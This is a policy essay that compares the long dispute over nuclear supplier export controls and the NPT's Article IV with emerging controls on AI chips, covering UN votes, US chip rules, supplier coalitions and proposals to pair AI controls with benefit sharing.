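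The wording is imprecise. "Few NPT parties" counts countries, so a treaty member that lost two hundred licences would count once. The category of countries with unsafeguarded programmes clearly includes India, Pakistan and Israel, but a supplier might also include a treaty member it suspected of undeclared work.

Even so, the claim is likely to be true of most developing countries, which buy few of the listed goods. The Non-Aligned states have had strong reason to publicize refusals but have rarely done so. This is weak evidence, though, because a hospital or factory whose order falls through may hear only that the seller can't deliver, and a government that still hopes to buy may prefer not to complain in public.

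The European Union publishes more data. Maletta and colleagues report that its member states refused 813 export licences in 2022, and that the refused sales were worth 0.04 per cent of the value of all goods exported outside the EU. Total exports were about €2.6 trillion, so the refused sales were worth roughly €1 billion, or a little over €1 million each on average.

The European figure covers all dual-use goods, including electronics, telecommunications equipment and aerospace parts as well as nuclear items. The EU does not break down its refusals by category, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved nuclear technology. The percentage is also small partly because the EU compares refusals with all exports, most of which, such as cars and wine, need no dual-use licence. The share of licence applications that governments refused would be more informative, especially if the EU gave it separately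 for developing countries inside the NPT.

The EU concludes that its controls "do not hinder legitimate trade". The figure for the value of refused items can't show this, because an item's value is a poor guide to what the buyer needed it for. A laboratory may have to put off a large project because it can't get one fairly cheap pump.

### Countries that bought reactors

Completed purchases are easier to observe than refusals. South Korea built four power reactors in the United Arab Emirates, and Bangladesh bought two from Russia. Russia is also building four in Egypt, which has refused an additional protocol for decades and told the UN in 2022 that it rejects making one a condition of cooperation. All three buyers belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and they bought from NSG members without belonging to the NSG themselves.

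Egypt is the most useful case because it rejected the suppliers' preferred standard of inspection and still bought a very large nuclear plant, though it needed a willing seller and a Russian loan. The United States has nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries, but an agreement only permits trade. A list of successful buyers also leaves out those who tried to buy and failed.

Statistical studies deal with this better, since they include the countries that never built a reactor. They typically use data on many countries over several decades to find which characteristics predict the adoption of nuclear power. Maletta and colleagues cite four such articles on why countries start, complete or suspend nuclear programmes. One, by Neumann and colleagues, compares 166 countries and focuses on the quality of their democracy. Maletta and colleagues read these studies as mostly finding that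 domestic politics and economics matter most, along with shocks such as nuclear accidents. The studies tend not to identify the NSG or national export controls as an important obstacle.

In another of the four, Elina Brutschin and colleagues (2021) studied what predicts whether and when a country introduces nuclear power. They found that a larger economy, fast-growing demand for electricity and dependence on imported energy all made it more likely. So did closeness to a major supplier of the technology. Accidents had only a minor effect.

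The finding about suppliers means that access to a seller makes a difference, but it doesn't show whether export rules were the reason. A country close to a major supplier may also get loans, training and political support from it.

The effect of the NSG's rules would be hard to detect in these studies even if it were large. Ghana and Kenya face the same NSG conditions, so comparing them can't show what those conditions do. Comparing reactor orders before and after 1978, when the suppliers first published their guidelines, wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 would have reduced orders anyway.

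The studies also mostly measure whether a country built a power reactor, which is what suppliers are keenest to sell. A country that has a reactor but could never buy enrichment technology counts as a success. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that export controls are not the main reason most developing countries have no nuclear power, but they provide almost no evidence about access to sensitive technology or dual-use machinery.

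### Whether controls attract trade

Some suppliers go further and suggest that countries gain trade by adopting export controls. Maletta and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Pryor and Preble, *Tracking the implementation of Strategic Trade Controls*, as an example of recent work that compares the adoption of controls with trade data. Countries that had adopted controls tended to trade more in high-technology and dual-use goods, as both exporters and importers. Officials in countries with new control systems have also said that their trade grew afterwards.

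A sensible explanation for this is that exporters worry less about selling a machine tool to a country whose customs officers can stop someone reselling it to a weapons programme.

But the extra trade could easily have led to the controls instead. A country that starts to manufacture electronics will trade more in sensitive goods and then find that it needs controls. Or a government that wants to join the EU or attract American investors may adopt controls at about the same time as it opens its economy, and the opening might account for all the extra trade. A researcher could test this by checking whether, after a country adopted controls, its imports of controlled goods grew faster than its imports of similar goods that need no licence. If both grew at the same rate, the controls probably weren't responsible.

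Even a causal result would not answer the Article IV complaint, which concerns the rules that other countries apply to the buyer. It might help the movement's case. If adopting the suppliers' rules lets a country import more, then countries that decline to adopt them import less than they could, and the rules are less voluntary than the suppliers say.

### What the counts leave out

Most of the trade that the suppliers' rules prevent probably never reaches a licensing office. A government without an additional protocol or a regional alternative can read the NSG's criteria and see that no member should sell it an enrichment plant. It therefore has no reason to apply and is never refused. Companies also turn down enquiries when they expect a licence to be too much trouble.

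The figures also leave out delays, since a licence that takes a year still counts as an approval. The NSG seems to know delays are a problem. In 2016 its members endorsed a paper on processing assurances between governments more efficiently, and they finished reviewing it in 2024. They have not published data on how long buyers wait.

Sanctions are a separate obstacle. When the UN General Assembly took up peaceful uses in recent years, Cuba and Iran both complained about American and European sanctions. A sanction can stop a bank from handling a payment for equipment that is on no nuclear control list. Maletta and colleagues argue that critics should direct much of their complaint at individual governments rather than at the NSG, which imposes no restrictions on particular countries. They are right about who makes the decisions, but that does little to help a buyer whose purchase is blocked.

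Governments can also block nuclear assistance without refusing a licence. In 2003, Mark Hibbs reported in the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* that the IAEA had been preparing to help Iran convert uranium into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The United States intervened in 1983, and the agency dropped the plan. Iran was then an NPT member with comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors had not accused it of breaking them. Iran later turned to China, which supplied designs for a conversion plant. The United States persuaded China to withdraw in 1997, and Iran finished the plant itself.

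Both sides can cite this case. Iran can say that it asked for help openly through the IAEA, the agency that the treaty's members rely on, and was refused for political reasons. The United States can say that its suspicions were sound, because Iran later admitted to inspectors that it had begun secret work on centrifuges in 1985. Nobody can know whether Iran would have stayed open if the IAEA had helped. The NSG had stopped meeting by 1983, so the episode is evidence about American influence more than about the supplier clubs.

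In 1998, under American pressure, Ukraine withdrew from a more ordinary sale, a contract to supply turbines for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr. Turbines turn steam into electricity and are of no use in a bomb, and the reactor was to be under safeguards. This case is closer to what the movement complains about than a refused enrichment plant, and a count of refused licences would miss it too. Russia supplied the equipment instead, and the plant began producing electricity in 2011.

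### The money for technical cooperation

Suppliers often answer complaints about access by pointing to the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which trains people and buys equipment. The Vienna Group of Ten says 146 states have taken part, including 35 of the least developed countries.

Its money comes mainly from the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which governments contribute voluntarily. The fund's annual target was roughly €90 million in the early 2020s. Divided equally among 146 states, that would be a little over €600,000 each, which could pay for some training and laboratory equipment. A single large power reactor costs several billion euros.

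Donors have also paid for projects outside the fund. The Peaceful Uses Initiative set out to raise $100 million starting in 2010, and the United States pledged half. In 2022 a group of countries began a "sustained dialogue" to bring together governments, companies and development agencies, but it has no funding mechanism of its own.

The programme has also helped countries that are not allies of the suppliers. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had together received more than $55 million from it between 1997 and 2007. The auditors considered this a problem and wanted closer oversight. Countries can receive help without comprehensive safeguards, although the IAEA sets extra conditions for work in four sensitive areas of technology.

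So the suppliers can fairly say that they help pay for peaceful nuclear technology in countries they distrust. But the sums are small, and because contributions are voluntary, a donor unhappy with the programme can give less.

### What the suppliers changed and what they kept

The NSG acknowledges that outsiders suspect it of trying to keep nuclear technology from them, partly because they had no say in the guidelines. Its members "understand the reasons for these concerns", according to the IAEA circular. They have responded mainly by explaining themselves better.

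After the 1995 Review Conference called for more transparency, the NSG set up a working group, which led to public seminars in Vienna in 1997 and New York in 1999 and a website in 2002. The group now publishes a short explanation of each change to its control lists. In 2025 it invited African governments that follow its guidelines, or are considering it, to an event alongside its annual meeting in South Africa. But since 2022 its members have several times failed to agree on the public statement that usually follows the meeting, so in this respect the group has become less open.

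They have also relaxed some technical controls. In 2020, for example, the Zangger Committee clarified that nuclear-grade graphite needs no control if the buyer won't use it in a reactor, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). The change is small, but it helps industrial customers.

The NSG has grown from the fifteen governments that published the first guidelines to 48 members, and now includes Argentina, Brazil, China, Mexico and South Africa. The group says it is open to more suppliers. A new member should be able to supply listed goods, or at least have them pass through its territory, so the group has grown by admitting countries that had become exporters. A country that only buys can declare that it follows the guidelines, and the NSG will list it on its website, but the declaration gives it "no rights or privileges".

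The members have kept control of everything that decides a sale. They still adopt rules by consensus among themselves, keep their denial notices confidential and let each government refuse to sell to a treaty member that has met every formal condition. They have not withdrawn the requirement for comprehensive safeguards or the 2011 criteria. The Zangger Committee (2025), which includes most NSG members, proposed a paragraph for the 2026 final document that would have mentioned the committee by name. Buyers have withheld that endorsement since 1975.

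## How the complaint reached chips and AI

At a Review Conference, any supplier can keep the Article IV complaint out of the final document. In the UN General Assembly, no country has a veto and most resolutions need only a simple majority of votes cast. China took the complaint there in 2021 and widened it from nuclear goods to technology in general. The Assembly has since adopted four versions of its resolution, "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". None is binding, so suppliers can ignore them as they ignore a Non-Aligned working paper, but the votes show which states support the complaint. China now openly applies it to artificial intelligence.

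### One phrase from three treaties

The resolutions connect the NPT to two other treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. As Maletta and colleagues point out, all three recognize a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The biological and chemical treaties also have a supplier club, the Australia Group, whose members have coordinated exports of chemicals, pathogens and laboratory equipment since 1985.

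Linking the three promises brings in governments that care little about reactors. The argument over the biological treaty became more heated during the Covid-19 pandemic, when countries disagreed about sharing vaccines and the technology to make them. A health ministry that could not get vaccine technology and an energy ministry that could not get centrifuges can support the same resolution, even though they were refused for different reasons.

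But each treaty promises access only in its own field, and none mentions computer chips. China covers this gap by referring to peaceful uses of science and technology in general. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, China and 53 African countries went further and declared the peaceful use of technology "an inalienable right conferred by international law". The phrase "inalienable right" comes from Article IV of the NPT, where it covers only nuclear energy, and no treaty confers such a right over all technology.

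### How the demands changed

In the 2021 resolution, the Assembly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, which he published in June 2022. Several governments repeated nuclear grievances in their replies. Saudi Arabia, for example, objected to agreements outside the NPT that make it harder for developing countries to get technology they need.

China proposed much more, asking the Assembly to consider negotiating a universal, non-discriminatory framework for export controls and to set up an expert group or working group on peaceful uses. The 2022 resolution stated that export control regimes should be "transparent and open to participation by all states", which is almost exactly what the Non-Aligned states had asked for in their 2019 working paper.

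By 2024 China had dropped the universal framework and the working group. In the new text, it asked only that the regimes be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", and encouraged states to write guiding principles "as appropriate". The Nuclear Suppliers Group could already claim to meet that standard, since it holds seminars for outsiders and its mandate is for suppliers.

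Maletta and colleagues describe this as a slight moderation but don't explain it. China may have wanted more votes. It also had little to gain from opening the clubs to everyone, because it belongs to the NSG and has been the main obstacle to India joining.

The sponsors criticized individual supplier governments more harshly even as they asked for less change in how the clubs work. The 2021 and 2022 texts expressed concern that undue restrictions "persist". In 2024 the Assembly called them "increasing", added that they included unilateral coercive measures that violate international law, and complained that states were using non-proliferation arrangements to impose them.

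China submitted a fourth version in autumn 2026. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, passed it on 31 October, Beijing time. According to the Chinese business news service Yicai, the foreign ministry said the text urges countries to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. Like the NPT's 2010 action plan, this wording lets supplier governments keep any controls they consider lawful.

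The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December, Beijing time. That day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, linked it to AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua. He said AI and other new technologies were developing quickly while the gap between North and South kept growing, and he accused some countries of misusing export controls to build a technological "iron curtain".

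### Who voted for the resolutions

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Notable wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | Undue restrictions "persist" |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | Control regimes should be open to all states |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | Restrictions are "increasing"; regimes should be inclusive within their mandates |
| 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | States should avoid restrictions that conflict with their obligations |

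The Chinese foreign ministry said the 2026 text passed with a high vote, but neither of its announcements gave a count, so they don't show whether support has continued to grow.

Between 2021 and 2024 the resolution gained 27 votes, while the number of opponents did not fall. An increase of 19 in the number of countries taking part and a drop of eight in abstentions account for the whole gain. China seems to have won over countries that had been absent or had abstained, but made no overall progress with those that opposed the resolution.

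The Non-Aligned Movement did not vote as a bloc. Some of the 78 votes in favor in 2021 came from countries outside it, such as China, Russia and Kazakhstan, so more than 40 of its roughly 120 members must have abstained, voted against or stayed away. In 2024, as few as about 20 members could have done so.

The votes also split the NSG. China, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa supported all three of the earlier resolutions, and Mexico abstained each time. Brazil, which was finishing a term as the group's chair, moved from abstaining in 2022 to voting in favour in 2024, while Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against. Two of the suppliers most sympathetic to the Non-Aligned complaint thus took opposite sides. The number of opponents stayed at 53 even though Argentina had joined them, so at least one other country must have stopped voting against.

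Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates have told the IAEA that they follow the NSG's guidelines, yet all four voted in favour each time. India has told the IAEA the same but abstained. A government can evidently apply the suppliers' rules at home and still vote for a text that criticizes them.

### A Chinese campaign or an old grievance

Some governments and analysts believe China is mainly trying to discredit the controls the United States and its partners placed on semiconductors, chipmaking machines and quantum computers. There is good evidence for this. China raised the resolution in meetings between heads of state, and at the Beijing summit the African governments promised to support it. Two months later, seven more states, six of them African, joined as sponsors before the committee voted, according to a United Nations record.

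In committee, states also voted separately on one introductory paragraph and kept it by 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions. The full Assembly vote that year also had 53 votes against, which suggests the opponents were well organized too. In 2024 they were also more willing to name China as the force behind the text. They argued that the real threat to export controls was China's policy of military-civil fusion, which is meant to help its armed forces benefit from civilian technology.

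China's export controls weaken its case as a defender of open trade. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in some semiconductors, and in 2025 it placed wide controls on rare earths. Foreign manufacturers had come to depend on China for these materials, much as Chinese AI companies depended on American chip designs.

But the complaint is much older than China's campaign. In the 1990s and early 2000s, India sponsored General Assembly resolutions calling for all interested states to negotiate non-discriminatory guidelines on transfers of dual-use technology. Those resolutions also passed over the opposition of most Western suppliers. India has since obtained its exemption from the NSG, joined other export control regimes and begun to abstain when China makes a similar demand.

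Chips may have motivated China's first resolution, even though it passed in December 2021, ten months before the United States introduced its broad controls on AI chips. The United States had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips in 2019 and 2020, so China had a grievance about semiconductors by the time the resolution passed.

China's motives probably explain why the resolution exists and why its support grew so quickly, but not why so many governments were willing to vote for it. A government gives up little by voting for a resolution, and some supporters may only have wanted to please an important trading partner. Others had been making the same complaint about reactors, chemicals and vaccines for decades.

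The dispute over chips also strengthens the old complaint. A nuclear supplier can say it refuses a sale to prevent the spread of weapons, as the NPT requires. American officials defend chip controls as a way to limit China's military capabilities, but as Maletta and colleagues note, they have also described export controls as a way to stay ahead in key technologies. The military reason depends on what a buyer might do with the chips, while the aim of staying ahead could justify refusing them to any country that might become a competitor.

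### American chip controls

An AI supplier club would have to start from controls that are mostly American. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. It also applied the rule to many chips made abroad with American technology. This was essential because Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, has them made by TSMC in Taiwan.

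A year later the department extended the licensing system to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, partly because it feared that buyers there would resell chips to China. Governments that had no part in the dispute between the United States and China now needed American permission to build a large data centre.

The closest AI equivalent to a general set of nuclear supply conditions came in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted the world into three tiers:

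- The United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries could buy only a limited number, initially about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027.
- About two dozen countries, including China, Russia and Iran, remained largely cut off.

Countries in the middle tier had several ways to get more chips than their national limit allowed. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit. A government that signed an agreement with the United States on security and export controls could double its limit. A company that met American security standards could apply for a separate and much larger allowance. American cloud companies could build data centres in these countries, provided they kept most of their computing power in the United States and the top tier and put no more than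 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

Like the NSG's criteria, these conditions require export controls and security measures from the buyer. But a country that wants enrichment equipment can in principle meet the NSG's criteria, whereas the framework let middle-tier countries raise their limits but gave no criteria for moving to the top tier. The middle tier included India, Brazil and Israel, as well as Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, which belong to the NSG. None of the 18 favoured partners belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement.

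The framework also capped quantity, which the nuclear suppliers have never done. The United States would have limited the total computing power a country could import, even if nobody had doubts about its use.

Most of the rules were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind them and told officials not to enforce them. It said the rules would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The complaint about second-tier status is close to the Non-Aligned objection about discrimination, although the administration was also concerned about lost sales.

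The withdrawal left the earlier licensing requirements in place. In the following months, the United States relied more on individual deals. It agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to invest in data centres in the United States. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

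A rich country can do better by negotiating its own deal than under a national limit. A poorer one no longer faces a published limit, but it has less to offer in return for chips and may not know what terms to ask for. Nuclear trade has the same difference between the NSG's written criteria and the cooperation agreements that the United States negotiates with each partner.

The rules for China also changed in January 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips below the newest generation, including Nvidia's H200, and began to decide case by case. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips before export, and a company could send China no more than half as many as it had sold to American customers. The government also arranged to collect 25 per cent on the sales.

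That charge is hard to explain as a security measure. Paying the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese armed forces, and if the chip wouldn't help them anyway, the security reason for controlling it is weak. China has also not always wanted the chips it was offered. In 2025, partly to support Chinese manufacturers, its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the United States had approved for sale.

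### The suppliers' coalitions

The United States cannot enforce all these controls alone, because other countries make some of the most important equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential tools. In January 2023, the three governments reached an understanding on restricting sales to China. They did not publish it, but Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands expanded its controls in September.

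The arrangement among chip suppliers is probably the closest existing thing to an AI supplier club. It is quite similar to the London meetings of 1975, when seven nuclear suppliers agreed on rules in private and applied them through their own laws. There are fewer chip suppliers, and their purpose is narrower because they are mainly concerned with one buyer.

Forty-two governments already coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. But it works by consensus and Russia is a member, so new controls have been difficult to agree since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some members have therefore adopted matching national controls outside it. In September 2024 the United States began to exempt countries from certain licence requirements, including for some chipmaking and quantum technology, if they introduced equivalent controls. Argentina, India,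 Mexico and South Africa belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but they cannot veto controls that others adopt outside it.

The newest coalition is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its early signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They agreed to cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

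Pax Silica is not yet a supplier club like the nuclear ones. Its declaration is not binding and contains no list of controlled goods, common conditions of sale or procedure for sharing export refusals. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have the most important factories and machines, did not sign it at the launch. For most members, its purpose is at least as much to attract investment and reduce dependence on China as to control exports.

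Singapore, Qatar, the Emirates and India belong to both Pax Silica and the Non-Aligned Movement. The nuclear suppliers took decades to bring in developing countries, and mostly admitted those that could already export. The organizers of Pax Silica invited countries that have money, energy, engineers or a large market, even if they don't make advanced chips. The Emirates voted for China's UN resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 and then joined an American coalition, so their votes were a poor guide to which suppliers they would work with.

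### What governments have promised on access

Governments have made many promises about access to AI, nearly all in non-binding documents. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and sustainable development without a vote. In July, also without a vote, it adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which the United States co-sponsored. China's text called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment but did not mention export controls, so the United States could accept it.

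That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. They agreed to help developing countries with training, data and computing resources, and to consider voluntary ways to fund this. UN documents of this kind usually refer to transferring technology on mutually agreed terms, which leaves the seller free to refuse. The secretary-general, António Guterres, later proposed a global AI fund with a target of up to $3 billion, which is less than a single very large AI data centre can cost.

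The compact also called for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, and the dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can use the dialogue to discuss the gap between rich and poor countries, but its mandate is to exchange views and experience, so it cannot negotiate supply terms or examine a refused export.

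Agreement on the UN's role has since weakened. In September 2025 the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control or govern AI centrally. The following February, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November the Assembly's economic committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft.

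That vote does not measure support for access to chips, because a government could favour sharing AI and still object to the draft's language or to the UN's role. But fewer than half of the participating states voted for the draft, compared with well over half for China's peaceful-uses resolution in 2024. Although states widely agreed in 2024 on helping developing countries, they evidently have not agreed on where to negotiate that help.

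The Group of 77, a coalition of 134 developing countries at the UN, met with China in Havana in September 2023 to discuss science and technology. It rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries, and said that states which dominate information technology should not use it to contain the development of others. The complaint is mainly about market power and politics, and does not rely on any particular treaty.

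The Non-Aligned states have borrowed more from the nuclear debate. Uganda spoke for them in the First Committee in October 2025, a year when China had no resolution before the committee. The Non-Aligned Movement (2025) said that measures on military AI should not undermine "equitable access" or members' "inalienable right" to benefit from AI for peaceful purposes. The movement also asked for training, equipment and technology transfers, and wanted any rules on military AI to come from the UN, with all states taking part equally.

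The movement claims less for AI than for nuclear energy. In the same statement, it asserts a right to acquire, import and export nuclear material, equipment and technology. For AI it asserts a right to "harness the benefits", which a country could perhaps do by renting access to a foreign company's system. It complains of undue restrictions on nuclear exports but does not mention chips. One reason for the caution may be that some members have just reached agreements with the United States, but the AI claim is also new and appears in only one paragraph of a long statement.

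The Non-Aligned Movement uses similar language throughout the speech. It asks for cooperation without discrimination or restriction under the chemical weapons treaty, and for a body open to all members to support exchanges under the biological weapons treaty. It also defends a right to peaceful uses of space technology. The movement habitually claims access whenever governments discuss controls on a technology with military uses, so its diplomats could have written the AI paragraph without a specific dispute over chips.

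India shows how a government can work on both sides. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, it promoted a voluntary charter for spreading access to basic AI resources, and in the same week it joined Pax Silica.

### Whether any treaty promises access to AI

The largest difference from the nuclear dispute is that no treaty in force appears to commit its members to share AI technology or its benefits. A developing country that objects to nuclear export conditions can quote Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and argue about what "fullest possible exchange" requires, but it has no equivalent clause to quote for chips.

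The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first treaty specifically about AI that governments negotiated as binding. Its members promise to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also agree to cooperate and exchange information, and the treaty encourages them to help other countries act consistently with its terms. This is help with regulation, so a member could comply fully without sharing any chips, computing power or models.

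Older treaties contain broader language. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in force since 1976, recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. This right might support an argument that governments should not keep useful AI from people who need it. But it belongs to individuals rather than states, the covenant sets no terms of supply, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

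The biological and chemical conventions might matter in a few cases. For example, a public laboratory that wants an AI system to help design vaccines could argue that the software is part of the technological information that members of the biological convention should exchange. The argument would be much weaker for a shipment of chips that the laboratory could use for almost anything.

Trade law gives China a more practical route. In December 2022 it requested consultations at the World Trade Organization over United States chip controls. Trade rules generally forbid restrictions on exports, so China did not have to show that anyone had promised it chips. But the rules also let members protect their essential security interests, and the United States maintains that it alone can judge what those are. The organization's appeals body has also been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a government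 that loses can block the result by appealing.

China's General Assembly resolutions cannot fill the gap by themselves. Assembly votes can help show that states accept a rule as customary law, but usually only when support is very broad and includes the states the rule would affect most. The 2021, 2022 and 2024 resolutions each drew 53 votes against, including those of most leading technology suppliers.

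Suppliers of AI chips are in a simpler legal position than nuclear suppliers because they have not promised access in an AI treaty. They may face political anger, but nobody can yet accuse them of breaking such a promise. That would change if they offered access in return for other countries accepting limits on AI.

### Proposals to combine controls and benefits

Several researchers have suggested such an exchange. *Chips for Peace* (2024), a Lawfare article by the AI policy lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is one of the most direct proposals. Its title refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the IAEA.

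O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to use their control of the chip supply chain to build a coalition. Members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI in their own countries, sharing the benefits of safe systems with others, and preventing countries outside the coalition from undermining these efforts. The last commitment could include withholding chips.

The first suppliers would write the rules and offer benefits to those who joined. This could be quick, because a few governments control the necessary technology. But the duty to restrict exports would be fairly specific, while the duty to share would depend on what members later considered safe and affordable. A developing country could recognize this imbalance from Article IV.2, which obliges suppliers to help but sets no amount.

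*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a new international organization that would check whether each country enforces agreed standards for AI developers, and would certify governments rather than companies. Participating countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other specialized hardware to them.

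A buyer would at least know what it had to do, because the standards would be published. If it met them, an organization would certify it, and it would not have to persuade each supplier separately. This would answer much of the complaint that the United States gives different terms to different friends. Whether it also answered the complaint about procedure would depend on who writes the standards. A poor country could also be certified and still lack the money to buy chips.

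Another possibility is to enforce conditions through the chips themselves. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a Center for a New American Security report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, examines this approach. A protected component on a chip could, for example, check that the chip's software is authentic, report certain information about how the chip is being used, or stop it from working in large clusters without a licence. Suppliers might then sell to more countries, because they would not have to rely entirely on a buyer's promise.

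These mechanisms would serve some of the same purposes as safeguards on nuclear material, but it matters who controls them. IAEA inspectors answer to an international organization to which the inspected state usually belongs. If only the chip's manufacturer or the manufacturer's government controlled the mechanisms, a buyer might fear that either could monitor or disable its data centres during an unrelated dispute. An agreement would need to limit the information that suppliers collect and specify who could order a shutdown.

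In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that suppliers might share: resources for developing AI, such as computing power; access to finished AI systems; and the money that AI earns. A treaty could call all three "benefits", but they would leave the recipient with very different abilities.

A government that receives chips can train its own models and may keep using the chips after relations with the supplier get worse. A government that rents access to an American or Chinese system can use the system in schools and hospitals almost immediately, without building a data centre, but the provider can withdraw access at any time. A government that receives money can choose what to buy, unless export controls block the purchase.

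AI suppliers will probably find it easiest to share finished systems, because they can do so while keeping control of the underlying technology. Nuclear suppliers similarly prefer to sell fuel rather than the plants that make it. The Non-Aligned states' current wording on AI would allow this kind of sharing, but in their nuclear papers they defend each country's right to its own full fuel cycle. If they come to want the same independence in AI, access to someone else's model will not satisfy them.

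## What the nuclear record predicts for an AI supplier club

Suppose governments sign an AI treaty modelled on the NPT. Members limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development and let international inspectors check their large data centres. In return, each member gets a right to share in the benefits of AI "without discrimination". The few governments that control the supply of AI chips then meet separately and agree on their own terms of sale.

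Neither this treaty nor a chip club with common terms exists, so forecasts about them must rest on comparable cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One warning in those works is that clubs of advanced states can deepen the divide between countries that have a technology and those that don't. The history of the nuclear supplier clubs supports more specific predictions, but it is only one case, and the governments involved usually acted for several reasons.

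### What buyers and suppliers would probably do

Non-Aligned states will object more strongly to an AI club's conditions the further those conditions go beyond what the states themselves have agreed to. They accept comprehensive safeguards as a condition of nuclear supply, which treaty members discussed before the suppliers adopted it, but they resist the additional protocol, which the NSG required for enrichment sales on its own authority. This pattern explains which conditions they object to better than it explains when they object, since their wording became firmer between 2019 and 2025, when the suppliers' main rules hardly changed.

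For this to carry over, the AI treaty has to say fairly clearly what a member must do before it can buy chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes such a standard. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", suppliers would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be following its safeguards. If suppliers added no other conditions, a member with a clean record would have little to object to, though the agreement would permit sales to it without requiring them. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the opposite approach, a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI technology within a small club of American allies. Governments that combined that strategy with a treaty promising access to everyone could expect constant argument.

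The distance between the club's rules and the treaty's could also grow by accident. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt dangerous training runs by limiting computing power. It suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the limits, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips. The NSG kept almost the same rule on enrichment for 33 years, but a chip club would probably have to change its rules every year or two. If the treaty's members needed consensus to change the treaty's rules, those rules would soon fall behind the club's.

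The club will lose more goodwill by favouring a country outside the treaty than by applying strict rules to everyone. The exemption for India weakened the suppliers' best justification for their conditions, that nobody can safely sell without them. In September 2008, the Carnegie Endowment called the exemption's approval inevitable in some respects, because the United States, France and Russia expected to gain a lot from it and smaller countries could not object for long. A month earlier, it had pointed out that the draft exemption put no limit on transfers of enrichment technology to India, while the group was considering NPT membership as a criterion for those transfers.

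Governments would probably be even more tempted to make exceptions for chips, which they can use to reward allies and attract investment. The prediction that exceptions cause resentment holds if treaty members can see the exception and gave up something significant when they joined. If they gave up little, they would have less to resent. There is no good measure of lost goodwill in the nuclear case, though. The evidence is mostly complaints at Review Conferences, and no government left the treaty over the exception for India.

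A low refusal rate won't quiet the complaint if the club keeps its refusals secret. Nuclear suppliers may well refuse few requests, but buyers can't check, and the complaint has continued. The same would happen with chips if suppliers exchanged confidential notices about the orders they turned down.

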